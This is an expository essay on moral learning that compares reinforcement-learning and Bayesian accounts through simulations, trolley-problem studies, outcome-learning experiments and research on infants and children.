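A child whose carers reward her for good behaviour has a reason to behave well while they are around. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, ask why she does not stop when they leave, and propose that she builds an internal model of their approval and uses its predictions as a reward of her own. Her utility is

*U* = *R*ₑ + *c* · *R*ₛ + (1 − *c*) · *R*ᵢ

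Here *R*ₑ is the reward from the environment, *R*ₛ is the carer's reward, and *R*ᵢ is the reward that the internal model generates. The number *c* is 1 when the carer is present and 0 when she is absent.

The researchers tested this in simulations. An artificial agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, three of them blocked, and a simulated carer gave it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A three-step trip to the green square therefore brought a net gain of about 0.27 while the carer was present, and a net loss of about 0.14 once she had left. After 6,000 rounds the carer left, and an ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square. An agent with an internal model kept visiting it as often as one whose carer had stayed.

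The internal model also helped the agent learn in new surroundings. Agents that trained with one obstacle continued learning with five and no carer, and did about as well as agents that still received the carer's rewards. In another simulation, the carer rewarded the agent when a second player reached its goal, which required the agent to move a boulder out of the way. The agent with an internal model kept helping after the carer left.

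Rong and Kleiman-Weiner fitted the internal model by minimising the squared error of its predictions. This is not Bayesian updating, but they suggest that a hierarchical Bayesian model could be used instead. The agent would then learn what its carer approves of entirely by Bayesian inference, but the prediction "she would approve of this" would still have to become a reward. The formula for utility includes this step as an assumption, along with the assumption that the agent cares about the carer's approval in the first place. If *R*ᵢ is removed from the formula but the internal model is kept, the agent is in the same position as the anthropologist. It can still predict its carer's approval perfectly, but it has no motive to earn it once she has gone.

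These simulations show that such a mechanism could work, but they are not evidence that children have it. The mechanism can also go wrong by giving the agent values that differ from its carer's. When the researchers trained the internal model on a twelfth of the data, the agent learned to go round in loops that its faulty model rewarded, and it reached the green square less often.

A carer can also cause this kind of error by praising the wrong thing. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner point out that it would be more natural to praise the helper for moving the boulder than to wait until the other player arrived. But an agent that took such praise at face value would come to value moving boulders for its own sake. If Mina's father praises her whenever she gives back the truck, she might likewise come to value giving things back, whether or not it pleases her cousin. To avoid this, she has to work out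 which things her father approves of as ends and which only as means, and Bayesian inference is well suited to this. It could therefore determine much of *what* Mina comes to care about, even if some other process makes her care.

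## Learning morality from outcomes and feelings

Reinforcement is one candidate for the process that makes Mina care. A model-free learner keeps one number for each act in each situation and consults nothing else when she chooses. After acting, she revises the number by this rule:

new value = old value + η × (reward + value of the next act − old value)

Here η, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, and the expression in brackets is the prediction error. It includes the value of the next act so that earlier acts take on some of the value of the reward or punishment they lead to. Suppose Mina has to reach for a truck before she can pull it away, and her father scolds her only for pulling. A pull that ends in a scolding is worth −1 to her overall. Both acts start with a value of 0, η is 0.5, and she makes three attempts.

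| | Value of reaching | Value of pulling |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 |
| After attempt 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| After attempt 2 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| After attempt 3 | −0.5 | −0.875 |

Mina now dislikes reaching for the truck, though nobody has ever scolded her for reaching.

A model-based learner stores what each act leads to and how much she values each outcome. The value of an act is the sum of *P*(outcome | act) × *u*(outcome) over its possible outcomes. Suppose Mina thinks pulling the truck has an 80 per cent chance of earning her a scolding, which is worth −1, and that a pull that goes unpunished is worth 0.5. Pulling is then worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.7. If she hears that her father is out for the afternoon, the value rises to 0.5 at once and she takes the truck. If she were a model-free learner, her stored value would still be −0.875 after the same news, and she would have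 to pull twice without punishment before it rose above zero.

Psychologists tell the two apart by changing the value of an outcome. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, describes the standard test, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food, eats until it is full, and then returns to the lever. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, even though it no longer wants the food. In a related experiment, food that the rats were used to eating began to make them ill. Rats with little training stopped eating it sooner than rats with a long-established habit.

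Model-based learning need not be Bayesian. A model-based learner needs estimates of how likely each outcome is, which she could get by Bayes' rule or by correcting a running estimate with a fixed learning rate. Evidence that people think about consequences is therefore not by itself evidence that they are Bayesians.

### Recoiling from harmless acts

Moral philosophers have long puzzled over two cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In Switch, you can pull a lever that diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Footbridge, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people say you should pull the lever but not push the man.

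In 2013 the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett independently proposed that the two kinds of reinforcement learning explain this difference. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning: Conceptual foundations and normative relevance*, describes Cushman's version. When a person imagines pushing the man, this triggers a strongly negative value that she has stored from years of shoving people and seeing others do it. The five workers don't affect that value. She has no such history with levers, so her judgement in Switch comes mostly from her model-based system, which favours saving more lives. The proposal also gives an alternative to Nichols's explanation of why people judge doing harm more severely than allowing it, because someone who allows harm performs no act that could have a stored value.

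Cushman and three colleagues tested the idea by having people perform acts that looked violent but could not hurt anyone. Participants hit an experimenter's trouser leg with a hammer, knowing that it contained a plastic pipe, or pulled the trigger of a heavy replica gun pointed at the experimenter's face. Blood vessels near their skin narrowed, a sign of aversion, and did so more than when participants made similar movements that did not look harmful or watched someone else perform the violent ones. If participants had been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have had a similar effect, but it produced no stronger a response than the harmless-looking movements did.

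A value stored for the act itself would explain this pattern. But the person who pulls the trigger also has more reason than a bystander to be uneasy, because she would be to blame if the gun turned out to be real. And hardly any of the participants can have shot someone before, so any value they had stored for shooting did not come from the results of their own shots. Greene suggests that people learn such aversions partly from other people's experience, which could include what they see in films.

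In a later study, Ryan Miller, Ivar Hannikainen and Cushman asked people how upset they would be by harmless acts, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, and by injuries they had not caused, such as a footballer's broken leg. People who disliked the harmless acts more were more inclined to condemn sacrificing one person to save several. Dislike of the injuries predicted those judgements weakly or not at all. Greene counts this as part of the evidence that people reject pushing the man because of how they feel about that kind of act, whatever its overall consequences. But the finding is a correlation, and people may come to hate acting out violence because they already think violence is wrong.

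### What stored values leave out

Alisabeth Ayars, Nichols's co-author on the studies of act-based rules, objects that stored values cannot explain the structure of moral judgement. People find many acts aversive without thinking them wrong. A medical student may recoil from her first incision and still believe that she ought to make it, so judging an act wrong must involve something besides aversion. Moral judgements also depend on more than bodily movement. A woman may make the same movement to push a man out of the way of a car as she would to push him under it, yet people would judge the two acts differently.

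A defender can answer that people store values for acts in a context, so that swinging a hammer at a shin feels different from swinging it at a nail. The values might even attach to an abstract act such as adopting the aim of harming a person, which would explain why people object more to harming someone as a means than as a side effect. But Railton describes a third trolley case, Loop, that counts against this explanation. The side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man on the way round. He is a means of saving the five, just as in Footbridge, yet a strong majority say that you should pull the lever. Each feature that a defender adds to the description of the act also leaves less for reinforcement to explain. Some other system has to work out what the agent intended and whom the act will harm, and the stored value then accounts only for the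 bad feeling.

Nichols himself objected that parents can simply tell a child the rule. May replied that instruction and reinforcement work together. If Mina's father scolds her over the truck without saying why, she could come to dislike the truck, the cousin or the living room. If he has told her not to take people's toys, she knows the scolding was about taking, and her dislike can attach to that. Words can also produce an aversion without any punishment. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps found that people's skin reacts to a signal if someone has merely told them that it comes before an electric shock.

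What Mina infers from her father's words could therefore change a stored value, and her later restraint would come from both an inference and a feeling. The two mechanisms would then be hard to tell apart by watching her. They are also more similar mathematically than people tend to think.

### Where Bayes' rule becomes a prediction error

When Mina estimated how often her father scolds, Bayes' rule moved her estimate by a shrinking fraction of the prediction error. The size of that fraction depends on her prior. Suppose she now wants to know how often some policy, such as telling the truth, turns out well. Before she has any evidence, she treats success and failure as equally likely, with as much confidence as if she had already seen α good outcomes and α bad ones. Statisticians call this a beta prior. After *n* outcomes, *g* of them good, her Bayesian estimate of the success rate is

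*m* = (α + *g*) / (2α + *n*)

Score the next outcome *x* as 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. A little algebra shows that the new estimate is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) / (2α + *n* + 1)

With α at 2, a Bayesian learner corrects by a fifth of the prediction error after the first outcome and by a seventeenth after the thirteenth. Because Bayesian learning also uses prediction errors, finding them in behaviour or the brain is not evidence against it.

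The predictions differ when the evidence changes direction. Suppose honesty turns out well eight times and then badly four times. The Bayesian with α at 2 ends with an estimate of 10/16, or 0.63. A learner who starts at 0.5 and always corrects by a quarter of the error ends at 0.30, because this method gives recent outcomes more weight. If the four failures come first, the Bayesian still ends at 0.63, but the other learner ends at 0.92. A Bayesian who suspects that the world is changing would also favour recent evidence, so the test works only if the experimenter knows whether people think the world is changing.

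A learner who counts successes records a slight improvement and a rescue from drowning as one success each, whereas a stored value changes more after the rescue. Only a learner who represents outcomes can adjust immediately when an outcome stops being valuable.

### Thirteen dilemmas with outcomes

In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) fitted both kinds of model to the choices of people learning from moral decisions. Their four experiments had 2,328 participants in total. Each participant faced 13 dilemmas adapted from historical events. In every dilemma, one option followed a moral rule and the other broke it for a larger expected benefit, as cost–benefit reasoning recommended. Participants chose an option, read what happened, and rated the outcome from −100 to 100 before seeing the next dilemma.

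In one dilemma, you are climbing a rope ladder out of a sinking ferry in 1987. A man below you has frozen and is blocking everyone behind him, and someone shouts that you should push him off. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two groups, which determined how such stories ended. In the cost–benefit group, pushing the man saved the other passengers, and leaving him there killed them all. In the rule group, if you left him alone, he fell by himself and the others escaped, but if you pushed him, he took the ladder with him and everyone drowned.

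The first experiment had 387 participants. In the cost–benefit group, the share who chose the cost–benefit option rose from 52 per cent in the first dilemma to 68 per cent in the last. In the rule group, where that option never ended well, the share fell from 56 to 44 per cent. People learned, but slowly. Outcomes had a weaker effect on how morally right people judged the acts to be, and in the second experiment the researchers detected no such effect.

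#### What the models credit with an outcome

Someone who pushes the man and saves the passengers could learn that acting works better than holding back, or that cost–benefit reasoning works better than following rules. Maier and colleagues call the second kind of learning metacognitive because it is about how to decide. They built a Bayesian and a model-free version of each kind of learning, and added two models in which people learn nothing.

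Each of the four learning models tracks outcomes either for two strategies or for acting and not acting. The Bayesian models use the beta prior described above and count good and bad outcomes separately for each option. The model-free ones use Q-learning, a standard algorithm, which here stores one value for each option. After every choice, the chosen option's value moves by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, of the prediction error. This error is the participant's rating of the outcome, divided by 100, minus the stored value. If someone starts at 0, has a learning rate of 0.25 and rates the first rescue at 60, the value of cost–benefit reasoning rises to 0.15. In all four models, people then choose by the same noisily rational formula as in Kleiman-Weiner's model, so they are more likely, but not certain, to choose the option with the better record.

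The researchers could separate learning about acts from learning about strategies because breaking the rule required acting in some dilemmas and not acting in others. In another dilemma, a vet who develops vaccines by experimenting on animals considers quitting. The rule against killing animals favours quitting, and cost–benefit reasoning favours staying. Suppose a participant in the cost–benefit group pushes the man off the ladder and later stays in the job, and both decisions end well. If she is learning about strategies, cost–benefit reasoning has two successes, and with α at 2 its estimated success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If she is learning about acts, acting and not acting have one success each. Both estimates rise to 0.6, so she is no more inclined to act in the next dilemma than at the start.

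The table shows the estimated percentage of participants whom each model fitted best in the second, third and fourth experiments, with the cost–benefit group first and the rule group second.

| Model | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, about strategies | 78.9 / 19.0 | 87.0 / 31.8 | 74.1 / 40.2 |
| Bayesian, about acts | 4.0 / 61.7 | 4.4 / 56.2 | 9.3 / 49.5 |
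| Q-learning, about either | 10.3 / 13.2 | 5.5 / 7.9 | 11.2 / 3.9 |
| No learning | 6.9 / 6.1 | 3.1 / 4.1 | 5.4 / 6.4 |

In every group, one of the two Bayesian models fitted best for between 81 and 91 per cent of participants. This supports Bayesian moral learning more directly than most experiments have, but the comparison was uneven. The Bayesian models used only whether an outcome was good or bad, while the Q-learning models used the ratings. People may have ignored how good the outcomes were, and if so, a Q-learner that did the same might have fitted just as well. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that they did not design the experiments to decide between the two kinds of learning. The outcomes also never changed direction within a group, though the models' predictions would have differed most clearly if they had.

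#### Looking for learned feelings

The second experiment, with 380 participants, included two direct measures. For the first, participants read new dilemmas and estimated how likely each option was to end well. The cost–benefit group was more optimistic about acts that broke a rule for a larger benefit, while the rule group was more optimistic about acts that followed a rule. Participants had evidently formed expectations about outcomes, as model-based learners would. The researchers caution that model-free learners might give similar answers if, when asked, they inferred from a bad feeling about an act that it would end badly.

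For the second measure, which drew on Cushman's work, participants imagined being actors who had to perform harmless violence, such as pulling the trigger of a prop gun in someone's face, and rated how they felt. If rule-breaking had acquired a negative stored value in the rule group, its members should have felt worse. The groups' ratings did not reliably differ (*d* = 0.06, where *d* is the gap between two averages in standard deviations).

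This is weak evidence against model-free learning in general. Adults have had decades to form feelings about guns, and 13 short stories may be too few to shift them. The stories might also have changed how people felt about a strategy without changing how they felt about pulling a trigger. But the result does suggest that the change in people's choices during the task did not depend on a new aversion to violent acts.

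#### From stories to donations

Participants applied some of what they learned to other questions. After the first experiment, the cost–benefit group scored higher on a scale that measures willingness to accept harm for the greater good (*d* = 0.56). In the second, participants divided £200 between a charity that promotes human challenge trials, which deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and one that supports conventional medical research. They knew that the researchers would carry out one participant's decision, chosen at random. On average, the cost–benefit group gave £97.70 to the charity promoting challenge trials and the rule group gave £86.73, a difference that was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test.

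The third experiment had 834 participants and three donation decisions. It again found a clear difference on the scale, but it did not detect one in donations across all participants. It did find an effect on donations among participants whose choices showed strong evidence of learning about strategies. Maier and colleagues had predicted this, because learning only that acting tends to go well has no bearing on vaccine charities.

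In the fourth experiment, 727 people completed the dilemmas and then, about two hours later on average, took part in what seemed to be an unrelated study by another university. Strategy learners still differed in both their donations and their answers on the scales. Participants had no reason to connect the two studies, so a wish to please the experimenters is unlikely to explain these differences.

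The strategy learners in the two groups may have differed from the start, which weakens the comparison between them. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but people became "strategy learners" through the choices they then made, and many more did so in the cost–benefit group. The effect on donations mostly depends on this selection, but the difference on the scale does not, because it also appeared among all participants in the first three experiments.

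### One learner or several

Most of the cost–benefit group seemed to learn about strategies, while about half or more of the rule group seemed to learn about acts. Participants were randomly assigned, so the two groups are unlikely to have contained different kinds of people. Maier and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because there is only one strategy of weighing costs and benefits but many moral rules. A participant who learned that not killing leads to good outcomes had learned little about whether to buy stolen financial records to catch tax evaders.

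If that is right, some of the people whom the act model fitted best may not have been learning about acts as such. None of the models represented learning about particular rules. In eight of the 13 dilemmas, following the rule meant not acting, so a participant who was learning to trust several prohibitions would have looked much like one who was learning not to act.

The mixture is compatible with the claim that one Bayesian process does all moral learning. A single Bayesian learner could consider hypotheses about acts, particular rules and whole strategies, and use the evidence to decide which level to rely on. This would resemble the overhypotheses that Ayars and Nichols propose. But the researchers fitted each kind of learning as a separate model and did not test one that combined them. Their results are equally compatible with a mind that has several learners and some way of switching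 between them. This is closer to the theory they started from, in which a control system chooses between rules and cost–benefit reasoning according to how well each has worked.

All these models also take the participant's judgement of the outcome as given. She already thinks it bad when the passengers drown, and she learns which way of deciding prevents it. In the decision theorists' terms, most of what she learns could be a doxastic change, in which she finds out how to get what she already values. Even the shift on the scale may reflect a belief about what works, so an observer who took it for a change in values could be mistaken. Maier and colleagues argue that such scales measure how far people rely on a strategy, not which moral theory they hold. Under all these models, someone who did not care about the passengers at all would never learn to care from these stories.

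### How far to trust a learned feeling

The experiments treat feelings as separate from a model of the world, which Railton thinks is a mistake. He argues that the emotional system learns in a sophisticated way, and that much of what people call intuition is the output of detailed models of what things are worth. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys show separate signals for a reward's size and its risk, which the brain combines when the animal chooses. People playing simulated foraging games choose almost as well as an ideal decision-maker. In his view, an intuition resembles a native speaker's sense that a sentence is odd. It arrives quickly and she may be unable to explain it, but it draws on much learning.

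Railton applies this to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story about two siblings, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception, and feel closer afterwards. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. According to Greene, Railton answers that the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, which people can sense even when they cannot explain it, and that the good outcome does not make the decision wise.

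He also doubts that a stored value explains Footbridge. Stored values fade when they stop matching results. If the bulb in his cellar stayed broken for weeks, he would eventually stop flipping the switch. But philosophers have thought about trolley problems for years, and pushing the man still strikes them as worse than pulling the lever. Cushman could reply that imagining a push that saves lives is a poor substitute for experiencing one, and that the pushes philosophers see in daily life still go badly.

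Railton also cites his students' answers to a case he calls Bus. A suicide bomber is running towards the closing doors of a crowded bus, and you can save the passengers by pushing a large man off the bus into the bomber, which will kill both. Of 42 students in one of Railton's classes, 70 per cent said that you should push, so an aversion to pushing people to their deaths evidently didn't determine their answer. The poll was informal, and Railton says that Bus differs from Footbridge in many ways. Greene replies that the students may have felt the same aversion but found it easier to override in Bus.

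Greene agrees with much of this. He once suggested that the reaction to Footbridge came from an innate response specific to personal violence, but he now thinks that learning plays the dominant part. He also accepts that emotional learning can be flexible. But a response that was learned slowly and carefully can still be rigid once learned: a person can overrule her horror at pushing the man, but she can't make it go away. More importantly, a good learning process gives good results only if the learner has a representative sample of cases and feedback that matches what she ultimately cares about. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly on the ice in Manitoba.

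The first condition fails in Footbridge because almost every shove people have seen did harm, whereas this one, by stipulation, does more good than any alternative. Greene concludes that people's feelings about such cases are no guide to whether an act with the best consequences is wrong, and that philosophers should stop using those feelings as evidence against utilitarianism. The first conclusion is persuasive if the feeling only records past consequences. But a philosopher who thinks that pushing the man wrongs him, whatever the results, can reply that people may also have learned to recognise that wrong. How people acquired the feeling does not settle whether Greene or this philosopher is right.

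Greene thinks the second condition fails when groups disagree. Many people learn their views on climate change or abortion among neighbours who approve of one answer and are cold to anyone who gives the other. The better someone learns which views are welcome, the more firmly she will share her group's errors. Greene therefore expects feelings to guide people fairly well on everyday problems within a group, such as lying and cheating, and much worse on disputes between groups.

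Railton likewise concedes that each person learns from a skewed sample, because she grows up in one family and one part of society. He uses this to explain prejudice without assuming an inborn hostility to outsiders. People from groups that others look down on often absorb the low opinion of their own group. Learning from a biased society would predict this, but an instinct to favour one's own group would not.

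A Bayesian can go wrong in the same way, but she can correct the error if she learns how her evidence was selected. Suppose half of all dealings with a neighbouring village go well, but people talk about 80 per cent of the bad ones and only 20 per cent of the good ones. Four in five of the stories a child hears will then be bad. If her feelings count each good story as +1 and each bad one as −1, her average will settle at about −0.6, although the true average is 0. A Bayesian who took the stories for a random sample would be just as wrong, but if she knew how people chose which stories to tell, she could work back to the correct figure of one half. The child's stored value doesn't preserve the stories behind it, so when she learns that they were selected, she can correct it only through new experience.

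Being able to predict consequences does not protect an agent from misleading feedback. Greene imagines a rat whose favourite food contains a slow poison that it cannot taste. The food seems good every time, so the rat will keep eating it, whether it is model-based and plans or model-free and follows habit. Greene says that the model-based rat is at least closer to a solution, since it could act on a warning if it understood one. People can understand warnings, but they act on one only if they already care about the outcome it predicts.

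May explains the change in attitudes to gay people by consistency reasoning. Railton thinks people's feelings changed as their experience widened, once gay people were open about themselves. Greene agrees that this is plausible and adds a reason why the change was so fast. Gay children grow up in families of every kind, including hostile ones, so the experience reached people who would never have sought it. By contrast, a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a black child.

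## Evidence from child development

Adults have been learning about morality for decades, which makes it hard to separate what they have learned from what they were born with. Children have had less time, and researchers can study them while they are still learning. If a single Bayesian process produced all of children's moral opinions, children would need evidence to form any opinion that wasn't built into their priors. They would also take account of how reliable the evidence was, and two children would form different opinions only if they had different evidence or different priors.

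### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a wooden shape with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. A second shape, the helper, pushed it up, and a third, the hinderer, pushed it down. When an experimenter then offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. Other infants preferred the helper to a neutral shape, and the neutral shape to the hinderer. Hamlin and colleagues concluded that the ability to judge individuals by their social behaviour is innate.

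Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber bounced after the helper pushed it to the top, and suspected that infants simply liked the bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied with experiments that compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She concluded that the climber's gaze explained the infants' preference.

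Other laboratories have struggled to reproduce the original result. In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2019) cites a count in which only 37 per cent of experiments by other researchers found the preference for helpers. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin for *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance.

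The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues (2025) tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories and kept the data from 567, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. In the social version, 49.3 per cent chose the helper. In a control version, where the object on the hill was inanimate, 55.9 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. About 300 infants saw the social version, so a result this low would be very unlikely if 60 per cent or more of infants that age preferred the helper in this display.

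The replication leaves open whether infants prefer helpers in other displays or at a later age. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, note that current meta-analyses still find an overall preference for prosocial characters when they include the failed replications. They showed 24 eleven-month-olds a puppet show over Zoom in which one rabbit returned a bear's ball and another ran off with it. Afterwards, 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helpful rabbit. Hamlin was one of the researchers, but the team had preregistered the study, and the person who timed the infants' looking did not know which rabbit had helped.

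Their next experiment is more informative about how infants learn. In one version, the first rabbit helped four times and then was unhelpful once, while the second was always unhelpful. In the other version, these behaviours were reversed. Suppose an infant assumes that nice rabbits help 90 per cent of the time and nasty ones 10 per cent. Four helpful acts and one unhelpful act then favour "nice" by 9³ = 729 to 1. Even with 70 and 30 per cent, the odds would be about 13 to 1. A Bayesian infant should therefore have easily told the rabbits apart, but only 27 of 48 infants looked longer at the more helpful one. One preregistered analysis found a small preference and others did not. When the inconsistent act came first, infants showed no preference.

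These results don't favour reinforcement learning either. Suppose a learner started at 0, scored help as +1 and hindrance as −1, and moved her estimate a quarter of the way towards each new score. She would end with a value of about 0.26 for a rabbit that helped four times and then hindered, and −0.76 for the consistent hinderer. The infants did not look longer when a rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change, or ten puppet shows may have been too many to remember.

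Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, tested five-day-old babies. The babies saw two looping videos side by side, one of a grey ball pushing another up a slope and one of a grey ball pushing another down. On average they watched the helpful ball, which pushed upward, for 46 seconds and the unhelpful one for 30, and 14 of 18 looked longer at the helpful one. In a control, the ball being pushed never moved by itself, so that it looked like an object, and only 6 of 18 babies looked longer at the upward push. However, babies looked longer at the downward push in the first trial of this control, so the control was not entirely neutral. A preregistered replication of the main experiment again found 14 of 18, but the researchers lost access to newborns before they could repeat the control.

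Five-day-old babies have had little time to gather evidence about helping, so if the result holds, babies are probably born with this preference. A Bayesian could call it a prior belief, but a baby can look longer at something without believing that it is good. The preference might only lead her to gather more evidence about helpful people.

Older infants may take the help in these shows as a sign that the helper cares about that particular recipient, as the title of *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) indicates. This would be an early version of Mina's reasoning about why her father helped a neighbour move house. Such an inference would fit a Bayesian account well, but it involves no moral judgement.

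### Hitting and sitting on the rug

By the time they go to nursery school, children treat some rules differently from others. The psychologist Elliot Turiel distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventional rules, such as the rule that pupils call their teacher by her surname. People who draw this distinction think hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it or the school had no rule against it, and they justify this by pointing to the victim's pain. But they think using a teacher's first name is wrong only where a rule forbids it, and they justify the rule by custom or good order.

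Judith Smetana (1981) asked 44 children, aged from two and a half to almost five, about ten misdeeds at nursery school. Some were moral, such as hitting a child or taking another child's apple, and others were conventional, such as not sitting on the rug at story time or not putting toys away. She asked how bad each misdeed was, how much punishment it deserved, and whether it would be all right in another place or without a rule against it. The children judged the moral misdeeds more serious, and were more likely to say they would be wrong in other places and without a rule. Smetana and Braeges (1990) found no sign of the distinction at 26 months. By 34 months, children were more likely to say that moral misdeeds would be wrong in other places than that conventional ones would, and by 42 months they also thought moral misdeeds more serious and less dependent on rules.

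Turiel proposes that children build separate domains of knowledge because they have different experiences with the two kinds of misdeed. A child who gets hit cries whether or not a rule forbids hitting, while standing up during story time has little effect until an adult objects. A Bayesian learner could use the same difference. Mina might see that children usually cry when hit, both at her nursery, where the teacher forbids hitting, and at her cousin's house, where nobody does. She would then have good evidence that the harm doesn't depend on the rule.

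Another explanation is that a victim's distress upsets children, and that this feeling makes some rules seem more than conventional. Nichols defended a view of this kind in 2002, long before *Rational Rules*. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his own glass of water before drinking it. This harms nobody, but people thought it more serious than ordinary bad manners, and thought its wrongness depended less on whether the host allowed it. Disgust seemed to have the effect that Turiel attributed to harm.

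Children could also infer the distinction from what adults tell them. Researchers observing families and nurseries find that adults tend to respond to hitting by talking about the victim, and to untidiness by giving orders or mentioning the rules. Ayars and Nichols's work on consensus suggests that agreement among adults could be further evidence, since almost every adult a child meets will object to hitting, while households differ about table manners.

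In 1985 Smetana told nursery children about acts with made-up names, so they could not rely on what they had heard about familiar acts. They tended to treat an act as moral if it made another child cry, and as conventional if an adult forbade it in one place but not another. This is good evidence that children infer what kind of rule applies. It does not exclude the emotional explanation, because the thought of a crying child may have upset them. A child who felt nothing could also give the same answers if she had noticed that adults everywhere disapprove of making people cry.

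The distinction between moral and conventional rules is also less sharp than Turiel supposed. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues (2007) asked adults about a ship's officer who whips a drunken sailor. Many more judged the whipping acceptable if it happened 300 years ago, when whipping was a normal punishment, than if it happened today. They treated a rule against harm as if it depended partly on custom. If people learn separately how far each rule extends and who can suspend it, we should expect such mixed judgments.

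### A norm from a single action

Children under three seem to grasp only what particular people, such as their parents, expect of them. At about three they begin to treat norms as coming from something larger than an individual. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) describe this change in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* and call three-year-olds "promiscuous normativists".

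In an earlier study, *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011), an adult performed unfamiliar actions in front of three-year-olds without saying that this was the right way to do them. Children took it to be the right way if she acted as though she knew the action well, but not if she seemed to be making it up. It made no difference whether she was obviously trying to teach them. In the 2016 study, children inferred norms even when the adult's words and behaviour gave no sign of any, and they objected when someone else broke them.

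Reward or punishment probably didn't teach them this, since nobody had praised or scolded anyone for the action. Nor were they just trying to stay out of trouble. *The emergence of human prosociality* points out that a child may follow a norm only to avoid sanctions, but enforcing an arbitrary norm when she is not affected suggests she cares about the group's way of doing things.

A Bayesian with suitable assumptions would also learn a norm from one action. Suppose Mina thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a strange object has a correct use, and she has a particular action in mind. If that action is the correct use, an adult will perform it 90 per cent of the time. If the object has no correct use, the adult will pick at random from five possible actions, including that one. After seeing an adult deliberately perform the action, Mina should be 66 per cent sure that it is the correct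 use. She should learn nothing from an accidental action, because it would be equally likely whether or not the object had a correct use. Consistent with this, Paulus and Schmidt's *The early development of the normative mind* reports that children infer rules from evidence as slight as someone acting intentionally.

A puppet then uses the object differently. If Mina treats the puppet like any other adult, its action is eight times as probable without a norm as with one, so her confidence in the norm should fall from 66 to 19 per cent. Children in these experiments protest instead. A Bayesian could reply that they think puppets are ignorant, which is reasonable if the experimenter has introduced the puppet as a newcomer. To test this, researchers could have a second confident adult use the object differently. Children with a strong prior should then doubt the norm, while children who are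 simply biased towards whatever they saw first should correct the adult too.

Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho (2017) showed that children can disapprove of behaviour merely because it departs from what a group usually does. They told children aged 4 to 13 and adults a story about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who ate different berries. Children disapproved of someone who ate the other group's berries, but older children disapproved less. Their disapproval did not depend on what an individual usually did.

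Inference would predict the difference between groups and individuals, since one person's habit probably reflects her taste, while a habit shared by a whole group is more likely to reflect a rule. The decline with age also makes sense if children gradually learn that many group habits don't reflect rules. But children might instead become better at suppressing a bias. The inferential explanation predicts that children who have met people with more varied customs will stop disapproving at a younger age than other children.

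Children also act on the norms they hear about. Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), in *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, asked 104 children aged three and a half to choose items for a tea party. Each child then heard someone recommend different items, either as what people use at tea parties or as what the speaker liked. Children gave up their own choice more often for the norm than for the preference, even when the speaker was another child, so they weren't just deferring to adults. This supports Nichols's claim that representing a rule motivates people to follow it, but doesn't explain where that motivation comes from.

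### Fearful and fearless children

The best evidence that children acquire a conscience in more than one way comes from Grazyna Kochanska, who followed children from toddlerhood. In a study published in 1991, she found that fearful toddlers whose mothers relied less on force showed more signs of conscience at ages 8 to 10, but she found no such link among less fearful toddlers. She then began a larger study of 103 children aged about two to three and a half.

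Kochanska's team watched how readily each child explored unfamiliar surroundings and approached new things, and asked the mother how fearful the child was. They also watched the mother get her child to tidy up and to leave some attractive toys alone. Some mothers mostly explained and coaxed, while others threatened or used force. They assessed how securely the child was attached to the mother, and recorded whether the child followed her instructions willingly and kept to them when alone.

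Among the fearful toddlers, those with gentler mothers showed more conscience. Among the fearless ones, gentle discipline made little difference, and secure attachment was the better predictor. Kochanska saw the children again at four and five, when she gave them games in which they could cheat while nobody was looking and asked them about moral dilemmas. In 1997 she reported a similar pattern. Gentle discipline in toddlerhood predicted later conscience in the fearful children, while a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted it in the fearless ones.

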